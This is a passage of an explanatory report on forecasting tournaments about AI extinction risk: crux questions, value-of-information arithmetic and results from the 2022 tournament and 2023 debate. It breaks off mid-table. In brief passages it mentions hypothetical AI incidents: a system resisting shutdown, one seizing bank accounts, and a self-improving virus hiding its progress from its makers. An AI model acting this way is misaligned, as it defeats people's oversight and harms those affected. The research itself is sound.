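# AI incidents as crux questions in forecasting tournaments

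## Measuring how much an event would change a risk estimate

In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to future events, and the organisers score those probabilities once the outcomes are known. Every question has resolution criteria, a written test for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. Since 2022, several exercises of this kind have addressed the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) destroys humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran three: a large tournament in 2022, a debate in 2023 between people who thought the danger remote and people who thought it serious, and a study that turned expert interviews into forecasting questions. Users of the public forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold have written similar questions.

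In the 2022 tournament, the organisers chose the questions. Participants in the debate and the interview study were also asked which nearer events would change their estimate of the danger, and by how much. The long-run outcome is the *ultimate question*, or U. A nearer event whose occurrence or absence would change someone's estimate of U is a *crux*, or c. Some cruxes concern capabilities or money, such as whether an AI system can write long programs without bugs. An *incident question* is a crux about harm done by an AI system or dangerous behaviour observed in one. Examples are whether an AI accident kills some stated number of people by 2030, and whether developers have to shut down a system that has been taking over bank accounts. A *warning shot* is an AI incident short of catastrophe that might alert people to a larger danger.

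Some of the forecasters were specialists, and the others were *superforecasters*, generalists with outstanding records on short-range questions. Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions about events at most two years ahead. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the account of the 2023 debate by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the average question stayed open for 214 days in one competition that compared superforecasters with other participants.

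A forecast of human extinction by 2100 can't be scored until most of the forecasters have died, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve soon can be scored properly but may have little to do with the danger, while clearly relevant questions resolve too late to guide anyone. Even the 2022 tournament, which mixed long-range and short-range questions, gives feedback slowly. At its first accuracy check, outcomes were known for 38 of 172 questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

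Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring as one remedy. Organisers split strong forecasters into separate teams and score each team on how well it predicts the other's median answer, which takes days instead of decades. This rewards careful thought, though two teams can agree and both be wrong. Another remedy is to look for early indicators, which can serve as cruxes. *Conditional Trees*, the interview study by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), gives an example from climate policy. Nobody can yet say whether climate change will kill or displace more than two billion people by 2100, but the average global temperature in 2040 will be known much sooner and would be evidence about the answer. If forecasters state beforehand how each possible temperature would change their estimate, others can check part of their long-run view within a working lifetime.

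### Two versions of the ultimate question

The exercises do not all use the same U. In the 2022 tournament and the interview study, U is human extinction from AI by 2100, where "extinction" means a world population below 5,000. AI must be a direct or proximate cause, which includes deaths that would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement in the preceding year.

In the 2023 debate, U is an existential catastrophe that AI causes by 2100. Both extinction and "unrecoverable collapse" count. Collapse means that, for at least a million continuous years starting before 2100, either world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below one million.

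A forecaster can therefore give different numbers for the two questions without having changed their mind, and no fixed factor converts one into the other. One skeptic in the debate raised an estimate partly because they noticed that a collapse this century would count even if the last people died in 2120 or 2220. The same skeptic later reversed some of the increase after working out that output below $1 trillion implied the death of at least 85% of the population. When the organisers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median skeptic's estimate rose from roughly 0.1% to 1%. Both the question and the participants changed between 2022 and 2023, so a difference between figures from those years doesn't measure a shift in opinion alone.

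### The arithmetic of a conditional forecast

Write P(U) for a forecaster's present estimate of the ultimate question and P(c) for the chance they give the crux. P(U|c) is the *conditional forecast*, the probability they give U on the supposition that the crux happens. P(U|not c) is the probability on the supposition that it does not. If the forecaster is consistent, these satisfy

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

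A forecaster's current risk estimate is a weighted average of the estimate they would hold if an event happened and the one they would hold if it didn't. So if the event would raise the estimate, going without it must lower the estimate. Someone who would worry more after a serious AI accident must worry a little less with each year that passes without one, though the drop may be too small to notice if the accident was very unlikely to begin with.

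Rosenberg and colleagues relied on this. They asked participants for P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), and worked out the fourth number themselves:

P(U|not c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)) / (1 − P(c))

Since a probability cannot be negative, the formula puts a ceiling on the conditional forecast:

P(U|c) ≤ P(U) / P(c)

In their example, you think there is a 1% chance that Alice leaves work on time, a 10% chance that she gets out of her four o'clock meeting by 5:30, and a 50% chance that she leaves on time if she does get out by then. These beliefs conflict, because the last two imply at least a 5% chance that she leaves on time. Forecasters do make this mistake, but it was rare in this debate. Of 647 sets of forecasts, the organisers excluded six that were still incoherent after they had asked for revisions or the participant had declined to make any. They also excluded seven sets that implied a probability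 of exactly 0% or 100% if the crux failed to happen, which they assumed were mistakes.

Such a conflict can also be useful. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on work done jointly with Rajashree Agrawal, describes a forecaster who starts at 10% for U, thinks through a related event, does the algebra and gets 13%. On this view, the inconsistency shows that thinking about the event taught the forecaster something. It also means that a reported P(U) may be less firm than it looks.

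The ceiling is most restrictive for people with low estimates. If a skeptic's estimate is 0.1%, an event the skeptic considers 50% likely can at most double it, to 0.2%. An event considered 10% likely can raise it to at most 1%, and one considered 1% likely to at most 10%. The estimate would reach these limits only if the skeptic would drop to zero when the event didn't occur, and hardly anyone would. McCaslin and colleagues give a more extreme example, an imaginary forecaster named Adeeb who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million. Adeeb must believe there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that would bring the estimate up to 0.1%.

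Forecasters with low starting estimates can therefore expect only small or rare updates. This follows from the starting number and is not evidence of a closed mind. The *relative risk*, P(U|c) divided by P(U), is the factor by which the event would multiply an estimate, and it is useful for comparing people with very different starting points. For any forecaster, this factor cannot exceed 1/P(c). An event that a forecaster considers 50% likely can at most double that forecaster's estimate, whether it starts at 0.1% or at 25%.

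### Value of information

A crux is worth asking about if it is reasonably likely to happen and would make a real difference if it did. *Value of information* (VOI) combines the two in one number. It builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no question with an old probability q and a new probability p, the divergence is

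D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they separate. It also has a meaning in terms of scores. Under logarithmic scoring a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever actually happened. D(p, q) is how much better someone who now believes p expects to score by reporting p than by sticking to q. VOI is the average of this gain over the two possible answers to the crux:

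VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

The same number comes out if one starts from uncertainty. The *entropy* of U measures how unsure a forecaster is:

H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − P(not U) × log P(not U)

Entropy is zero for someone who is certain and greatest for someone at 50%. VOI equals the expected fall in entropy from learning the answer to the crux. This equality holds only on average over both answers, although McCaslin and colleagues say in a footnote that the divergence for a "yes" equals the fall in entropy after a "yes". An alarming incident, for example, usually leaves a skeptic less sure than before, which raises entropy.

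Nothing could be more informative about U than the answer to U itself, which would bring the entropy down to zero. H(U) is therefore the largest VOI any crux can have, and dividing by it gives the *percent of maximum* (POM):

POM = VOI / H(U)

The published figures use base-10 logarithms, though the choice of base does not affect POM. In base 10, the maximum VOI is about 0.24 for a forecaster who puts the risk at 25% and about 0.0034 for one who puts it at 0.1%. Because the second maximum is about one-seventieth of the first, raw VOI figures for skeptics are very small on any question.

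Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because, in their view, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%. But the divergence itself ranks the two moves the other way, at about 0.00017 for the first and about 0.0015 for the second, which is nearly nine times as much. Expressed as a percentage of the maximum (POM), the first move is larger, at about 4.9% against 0.8%. POM is the figure to use for comparisons between the camps, though a high POM for a skeptic can still represent a small absolute amount, because the skeptic has little uncertainty to begin with.

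A crux can get a high score simply by including the ultimate question, U. If c were "AI wipes out humanity and the stock market falls first", a "yes" would resolve U, but too late for anyone to use the information. The essay on conditional forecasting therefore bans cruxes whose criteria overlap with those of U.

### Two worked examples

Rosenberg and colleagues use two imaginary forecasters to illustrate how useful the best questions in their debate were. One is concerned and puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 25%. The other is a skeptic who puts it at 1%, well above the median skeptic's estimate. Each has found a crux event with a 20% chance of happening.

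The concerned forecaster gives the crux event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their risk estimate falls from 25% to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). The divergence between 6.2% and 25% is 0.0536, and weighting it by the 20% chance gives 0.0107. The divergence between 29.7% and 25% is 0.0025, and weighting it by the 80% chance gives 0.0020. VOI is the sum of the two, 0.0127. Dividing by the maximum of 0.2442 gives a POM of about 5.2%.

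The skeptic's estimate rises to 3.37% if the crux event happens and falls to 0.41% if it does not. The weighted average is again the starting estimate, apart from rounding.

| | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of U today | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the crux | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if the crux happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Divergence if it happens | 0.0536 | 0.0076 |
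| Divergence if it does not | 0.0025 | 0.0010 |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Maximum possible VOI | 0.2442 | 0.0243 |
| POM | 5.2% | 9.5% |

So a question whose answer would either more than triple the skeptic's estimate or cut it by more than half removes, on average, less than a tenth of the skeptic's uncertainty, as measured by entropy. Entropy rises from 0.024 to 0.064 if the event occurs and falls to about 0.012 if it does not, which is four times as likely.

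For the concerned forecaster, who starts at 25%, bad news with the same 20% chance would have to raise the estimate to about 47% to be as informative as the good news that lowers it to 6.2%. Few people who are already worried would move that far because of a single incident. So even before looking at any data, we should expect incidents to score better as cruxes with skeptics than with concerned forecasters, at least in percentage terms.

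### Cruxes between two people

VOI concerns one person at a time. To find out whether a crux would settle an argument, the organisers used the *value of discrimination* (VOD), the amount by which two people expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer. For two forecasters with probabilities a and b, the size of the disagreement is the divergence taken in both directions:

G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

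VOD is the gap today minus the gap they expect later:

VOD = G(today) − (w × G(if c) + (1 − w) × G(if not c))

Here w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, calculated by multiplying their odds, taking the square root and converting the result back into a probability. VOD is positive if they expect their risk estimates to end up closer together and negative if they expect them to end up further apart. Dividing VOD by the current gap between their risk estimates gives VOD as a percent of its maximum.

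Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasters, Alice and Bob. Alice gives artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like breadth of ability, a 99% chance and doom a 60% chance, while Bob gives each a 1% chance. Alice would keep her doom estimate at 60% whether or not AGI arrived, while Bob would raise his to 60% if it did and lower it to 0.4% if it did not. Their disagreement is now 1.28, and it would vanish if AGI arrived and grow to about 1.5 if it did not. Averaging Alice's odds of AGI (99 to 1) with Bob's (1 to 99) gives even odds, so the expected disagreement is half of 1.5, or about 0.75. The VOD is the expected fall from 1.28, which is just over 0.5, or about 40% of the initial disagreement.

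In the example, Alice and Bob agree about what AGI would mean but disagree about whether it is coming, so events can settle their dispute. Waiting to see what happens helps much less when two people expect the same events but interpret them differently.

### Red flags

VOI weights each update by its probability, so it gives less weight to unlikely events, even those that would cause a large update. The 2023 organisers used a separate term, *red flag*, for an event that would greatly raise a forecaster's estimate if it happened, however unlikely it is. Some people also call such events "cruxes", which causes a lot of confusion.

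For the skeptic at 0.1%, an incident that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and would raise the estimate fiftyfold, to 5%, has a POM of about 1.9%. A question with even odds of moving the same skeptic to 0.15% or 0.05% has a POM of about 1.7%. The two are almost equally valuable to put on a list today, although only the incident would change the skeptic's estimate by much. If the incident were ten times less likely, its POM would fall to roughly a tenth, but it would still raise the estimate to 5% if it happened.

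The best measure depends on its purpose. Karger and colleagues were choosing tournament questions, and they advised picking events that are reasonably likely and would also shift the risk estimate. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would transform anyone's view of the risk of nuclear extinction but is extremely unlikely, while a naval skirmish in the South China Sea is far likelier but would barely change that view. Someone deciding in advance which AI accidents should trigger an emergency review, however, has no reason to leave out an event just because it is rare. A question about an AI incident can have a low VOI because the incident is unlikely, even if it would be terrible news.

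### What an event indicates and what it causes

A conditional forecast records what an event would indicate, which is not necessarily what it would cause. Participants in the 2023 debate estimated the probability of catastrophe conditional on the crux resolving "yes" by 2030. They could imagine the event alone changing while the rest of the world stayed the same, or they could consider what kind of world would contain such an event. Based on the written rationales, Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants did the latter.

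This can reverse the sign of an answer. A forecaster might think that AI regulation reduces the danger and still become more worried if Congress passed it, since Congress would probably have acted only after something frightening. One concerned participant would have put the probability of catastrophe at perhaps 25% if humanity had lived through a year of 15% economic growth. The participant took such growth to mean that AGI had arrived and had not killed everyone that year, which was somewhat reassuring. Karger and colleagues make a similar point about a carbon tax, which might look useless in a conditional forecast if governments adopt it only once Florida is under water. For policies, they suggest asking forecasters to suppose immediate adoption, so that the timing provides no information about what prompted it.

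An AI incident can both change the risk of extinction and reveal how high that risk already was, and these two effects can move a forecaster's estimate in opposite directions. Suppose an AI accident kills ten thousand people in 2029. The alarm might lead to rules that make later systems safer, but the accident would also show that AI systems can do such damage and that their makers failed to prevent it. A forecaster who would go from 1% to 3% has combined both effects, and nobody can work out the size of each from the total. That forecaster may well believe that the accident, taken by itself, makes extinction less likely. A rise or fall in the estimate therefore doesn't show whether warning shots are harmful or desirable.

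Forecasters may also imagine different events when they consider the same question resolving "yes". Rosenberg and colleagues, who credit Alex Lawsen with the suggestion, give the example of whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system holding out against powerful governments, while a skeptic may imagine a minor laboratory result that only technically meets the resolution criteria. If the worried person then reports a large update and the skeptic reports none, part of the difference comes from their having imagined different events, and tighter resolution criteria would remove some of it.

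## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Slightly more than half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described its origins in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Many people cited a table of risk estimates that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had published in *The Precipice*, although the estimates were one person's opinion. Then COVID-19 came, and some people claimed to have foreseen it. Karger and Philip Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what experts and good forecasters thought about such dangers and couldn't find one.

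The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Effective altruists have long taken AI risk seriously, and about 42% of the experts had been to one of their meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

### Stages and incentives

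The tournament had four stages. Participants made their own forecasts, then refined them in teams of superforecasters and experts, largely by exchanging written comments. Each team also wrote a rationale summarizing its members' arguments. The institute offered bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other participants' forecasts accurately.

The tournament used a version of reciprocal scoring for every question about a year after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, with closer predictions earning higher scores. Karger and colleagues accept that the method fails if people collude or all settle for a lazy guess, so the rules have to discourage both. Their proposal relied on strong forecasters predicting each other, but the tournament also required predictions about experts who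 had not been selected for forecasting skill, so a participant who thought the experts were wrong scored best by predicting the forecasts they considered mistaken.

Superforecasters predicted other participants' forecasts better than experts did, and within both groups the people with higher scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that among the top fifth of scorers, the median estimate of the chance of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five AI experts. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events, this favours the lower estimates. But superforecasters were better only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small circle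 who have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other. The expert median is also weak evidence because it comes from only five people.

### What participants predicted about AI

The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median forecasts for AI below come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

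| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Their estimate for 2030 is 200 times as high as the superforecasters', although both groups' estimates for that year are tiny.

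Anything that left fewer than 5,000 people alive would almost certainly also count as a catastrophe. Dividing each group's median extinction forecast in the table by its median catastrophe forecast therefore shows roughly how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. For 2100, this gives about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. A ratio of medians is not necessarily the median of the individual forecasters' ratios, but the closeness of the two results suggests that the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

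The superforecasters put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their estimate for an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. So forecasters could give a low estimate of the risk from AI and still think it deserved more work.

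The teams argued mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a practical way to kill nearly everyone. Sceptical participants stressed the second point. One team noted that uncontacted peoples alone number about ten thousand, twice the threshold for extinction, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. Others replied that an AI could cause extinction as a side effect, for instance by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metals corroding.

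Very small probabilities like these are hard to elicit reliably. In a parallel survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when answering in odds than in percentages. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, who had more settled views or more practice with probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

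### The near-term AI questions

The tournament's shorter-range AI questions were about capabilities, money and economic effects. Participants forecast scores on three benchmarks, or standard AI tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). They also predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Other questions covered American spending on computer research, the share of the US economy coming from software and information services, and labour force participation in rich countries. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* also covers forecasts of hardware costs, willingness to spend on AI training and the efficiency of algorithms.

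Two more questions asked about the arrival of powerful AI. One was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The other, which Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, sets out in full, was when a single "advanced AI" system would meet four criteria:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it
- answer questions well across diverse fields of expertise
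- solve programming problems at the level of a job interview
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play

The median date was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among AI experts.

None of these questions concerns an incident, and the institute's accounts of the tournament mention no other near-term AI question that does. The closest was the question about an AI catastrophe by 2030, but an event that kills 800 million people is far worse than a warning shot. Incidents did appear in the arguments. One team imagined a military computer virus, "Stuxnet II", that learns to improve itself while hiding its progress from its makers, then launches a real attack on 1 May under cover of the holiday's military parades.

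### Forecasts conditional on advanced AI

The organisers asked conditional questions about AI extinction only after the tournament, in a survey that ran from November 2022 to February 2023. Respondents did not work in teams and were not rewarded for accuracy. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the survey was running.

Participants were asked to "Assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arisen by 2070" and then give "the probability of human extinction" by 2100 and by 2200. AGI counted as having arisen if cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour, or if AI had transformed the world to a comparable degree. A second version asked them to assume "transformative AI" instead, defined by a year in which world output exceeds 115% of its previous annual record. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's tournament forecasts.

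| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100 if transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200 if transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

For extinction by 2100, AGI has a relative risk of about 4.4 among superforecasters and 3 among experts. Superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, and experts gave it a 20% chance. By the formulas from the previous section, if AGI did not arrive by then, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk would fall to about 0.11% and the experts' to about 1%. The percent of maximum (POM) is about 8% for both groups. This calculation is rough because it mixes the medians of different people, but it suggests that most of each group's uncertainty would remain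 even if AGI arrived.

The two questions were worded differently, which makes these updates even less certain. The tournament question specified extinction caused by AI, but the survey question did not mention a cause. Participants may well have assumed it was about AI. If they read it literally, the right baseline is the tournament forecast for extinction from any cause. The median superforecaster put that at 1%, and with that baseline the superforecasters' apparent update disappears.

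The same survey contains plain inconsistencies. AI experts gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2070 but only a 5% chance that the same growth threshold would be crossed by 2100, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Superforecasters made a smaller error of the same kind, giving 3.8% and 3%. Hadshar also found that about 26% of superforecasters rated AGI by 2070 at least 50% likely, while about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years.

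### Agreement about the near term

The institute compared the participants most worried about AI with those least worried. The two groups' largest long-run disagreement was about extinction from AI, but their forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators were surprisingly similar. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the same pattern between experts and superforecasters, who often expected similar AI developments over the next few years but disagreed about extinction.

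Superforecasters and experts were sometimes close, as in their forecasts of growth in spending on AI training. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives ranges of 6.4% to 11% a year for superforecasters and 5.7% to 19.5% for experts, both far below the 34% to 91% that the research group Epoch was using.

Different expectations about the next few years cannot explain much of the disagreement over extinction risk. Two people may expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about whether they are steps towards a dangerous system or improvements to a product. People may also rely more on their general outlook when no result will embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and they overestimated other people's long-range estimates. Participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also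 tended to give high estimates of nuclear and biological risks, which suggests a broader disagreement about how fragile the world is.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although the tournament offered money for persuading others. Over the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers on the date of advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread of the nine AI experts' answers grew by 35%. Several participants blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast, then waiting more than a week for comments and forgetting the details in the meantime. Some critics concluded that participants had engaged too little with the arguments, and the institute examined this explanation in its 2023 debate.

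### The later check of accuracy

By mid-2025 the first 38 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

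| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters' median date had been 2035 and the experts' 2030.

The more worried group was therefore less wrong about AI progress, which is some evidence in its favour, but weaker than four independent results would be, because all four questions measured the same rapid improvement in language models. The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

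Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public. As individuals, however, they failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly, so there was limited room to show skill.

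The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This gives some reason to be careful with the reciprocal scores. If participants with high reciprocal scores were simply better forecasters, one would expect the more accurate participants to share their lower risk estimates, but on these questions they did not. A second large group of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

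Even a longer accuracy record would not show which events should change an estimate of extinction risk. Karger and colleagues had said in their proposal that the simplest sets of early-warning questions rely on informed observers' hunches about what precedes a long-run danger. The tournament's organisers had not measured how much the answer to each near-term question would change participants' minds. As far as Rosenberg and colleagues knew, their 2023 project was the first to apply such measures to questions about AI. McCaslin and colleagues later used them to select questions from expert interviews. When AI won Olympiad gold ten years ahead of the superforecasters' median date, no participant had recorded a forecast of how that should change their estimate of extinction risk.

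## The 2023 debate between skeptical and concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them which events before 2030 would change their minds. The format was an *adversarial collaboration*, which *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes as a way for researchers with clashing models to jointly design studies that test their competing predictions. Each side has to show that it can describe the other's view fairly, often under a neutral umpire. The two sides then agree in advance what evidence would move each towards the other. Most of the relevant evidence would arrive only by 2030, so participants had to forecast how they would react to it.

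Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind. Isch and colleagues asked scholars who had taken part in one whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and about 41% gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated".

### What critics had said about the tournament

The 2022 tournament barely changed either camp's views, and Rosenberg and colleagues quote some of the explanations readers offered. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and doubted that they could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird wrote that comments and chat messages had dwindled as the tournament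 went on. Other readers blamed the experts, who they thought spent too much time with like-minded people.

If these critics were right, a smaller group with more time and better briefing should have come closer to agreement.

### Participants and format

The organisers recruited 11 *skeptics* from the tournament who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with good written reasoning and a cooperative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. For the *concerned* group, the organisers wanted 11 people likely to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Several of the concerned participants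 also had strong forecasting records on short-range questions, so the two groups were not simply forecasters and experts.

The organisers chose participants for their opposing views, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how opinion divides among forecasters or AI researchers in general.

The organizers asked participants for three to ten hours of work a week over eight weeks and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. Most of the remaining discussion was on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when an exchange turned combative.

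The skeptics did extra preparation. They read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how advanced AI could transform the world, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The project was therefore a reasonable test of whether skeptics would worry more once they knew the arguments, but a weaker test of whether the concerned group would worry less after spending time with thoughtful skeptics, because that group spent less than half as long on the project.

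### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes in the calls and on the forum, and the organisers also considered suggestions from the AI experts in their separate interview study. Every two weeks, they chose about 11 promising ideas and quickly wrote forecasting questions on them. Participants were supposed to spend about ten minutes on each of the resulting 33 "flash" questions. The organisers then wrote four questions more carefully, each meant to take about an hour. These covered AI regulation, tests for dangerous capabilities, two AI accidents of increasing deadliness, and explosive economic growth. The growth question ran until 2070, while the others had deadlines around 2030.

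For each crux, participants gave its probability and then, supposing that it had happened, answered the question "what is your probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100?" The organisers calculated the opposite case with the formula given earlier. Not everyone answered everything. Only nine of the 11 skeptics, for example, forecast one question about whether leading alignment researchers would become less worried. (*Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.)

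Ten minutes is very little time to imagine a world in 2030 and work out what it implies for 2100. The short format let the organisers screen many ideas, but it produced few detailed explanations, so the reasons behind a surprising answer are often unclear.

The organisers didn't ask about combinations of events, which matters for incidents because several might happen together. Suppose each of two events would double a skeptic's estimate. If the events provide independent evidence, both together would roughly quadruple a small estimate. If one almost always accompanies the other, both together would do little more than double it. Rosenberg and colleagues expect many of their cruxes to be related, so nobody can add or multiply the separate answers to work out how several events together would change a forecast.

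### How far estimates moved

The median skeptic began at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%.

| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The skeptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so it's hard to say that they moved toward the concerned group. Five skeptics raised their estimates because of something they had learned or reconsidered, four lowered theirs, and one more raised an estimate to correct a typo. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. The most worried skeptic and the least worried concerned participant started about one percentage point apart and ended less than half a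 point apart.

The concerned group's estimates fell mainly for reasons other than the skeptics' arguments. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, a much stronger language model than the one behind the original ChatGPT, and governments and the public were beginning to react. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates cited policy responses. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public awareness had shifted and a slowdown in AI research looked more achievable. Another went from 25% to 20% because relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% and mostly credited thinking harder about regulation, having hardly considered it in the original estimate.

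Of the other three, one had a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after humans arrived, another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it, and the third gave no reason.

During the eight-week study, real events changed some participants' estimates in a direction that the conditional forecasts hadn't suggested. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered those estimates substantially when policymakers merely began to pay attention. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as a sign that people may not update in the way they say they will. However, a general change in the political mood may be better news than any single law. Still, what people said would change their estimates was a poor match for what did, in one of the few places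 where the study allows that comparison.

### Could each side state the other's case?

The groups may have failed to converge because they still didn't understand each other. To test this, the organisers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's account of its own case with the other group's summary of it.

The table lists the themes the organisers found in each group's account of its own case. One of them is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that intelligent agents with very different goals would share subgoals such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

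| Argument | Did the other side's summary include it? |
|---|---|
| **Skeptics' case for lower risk** | |
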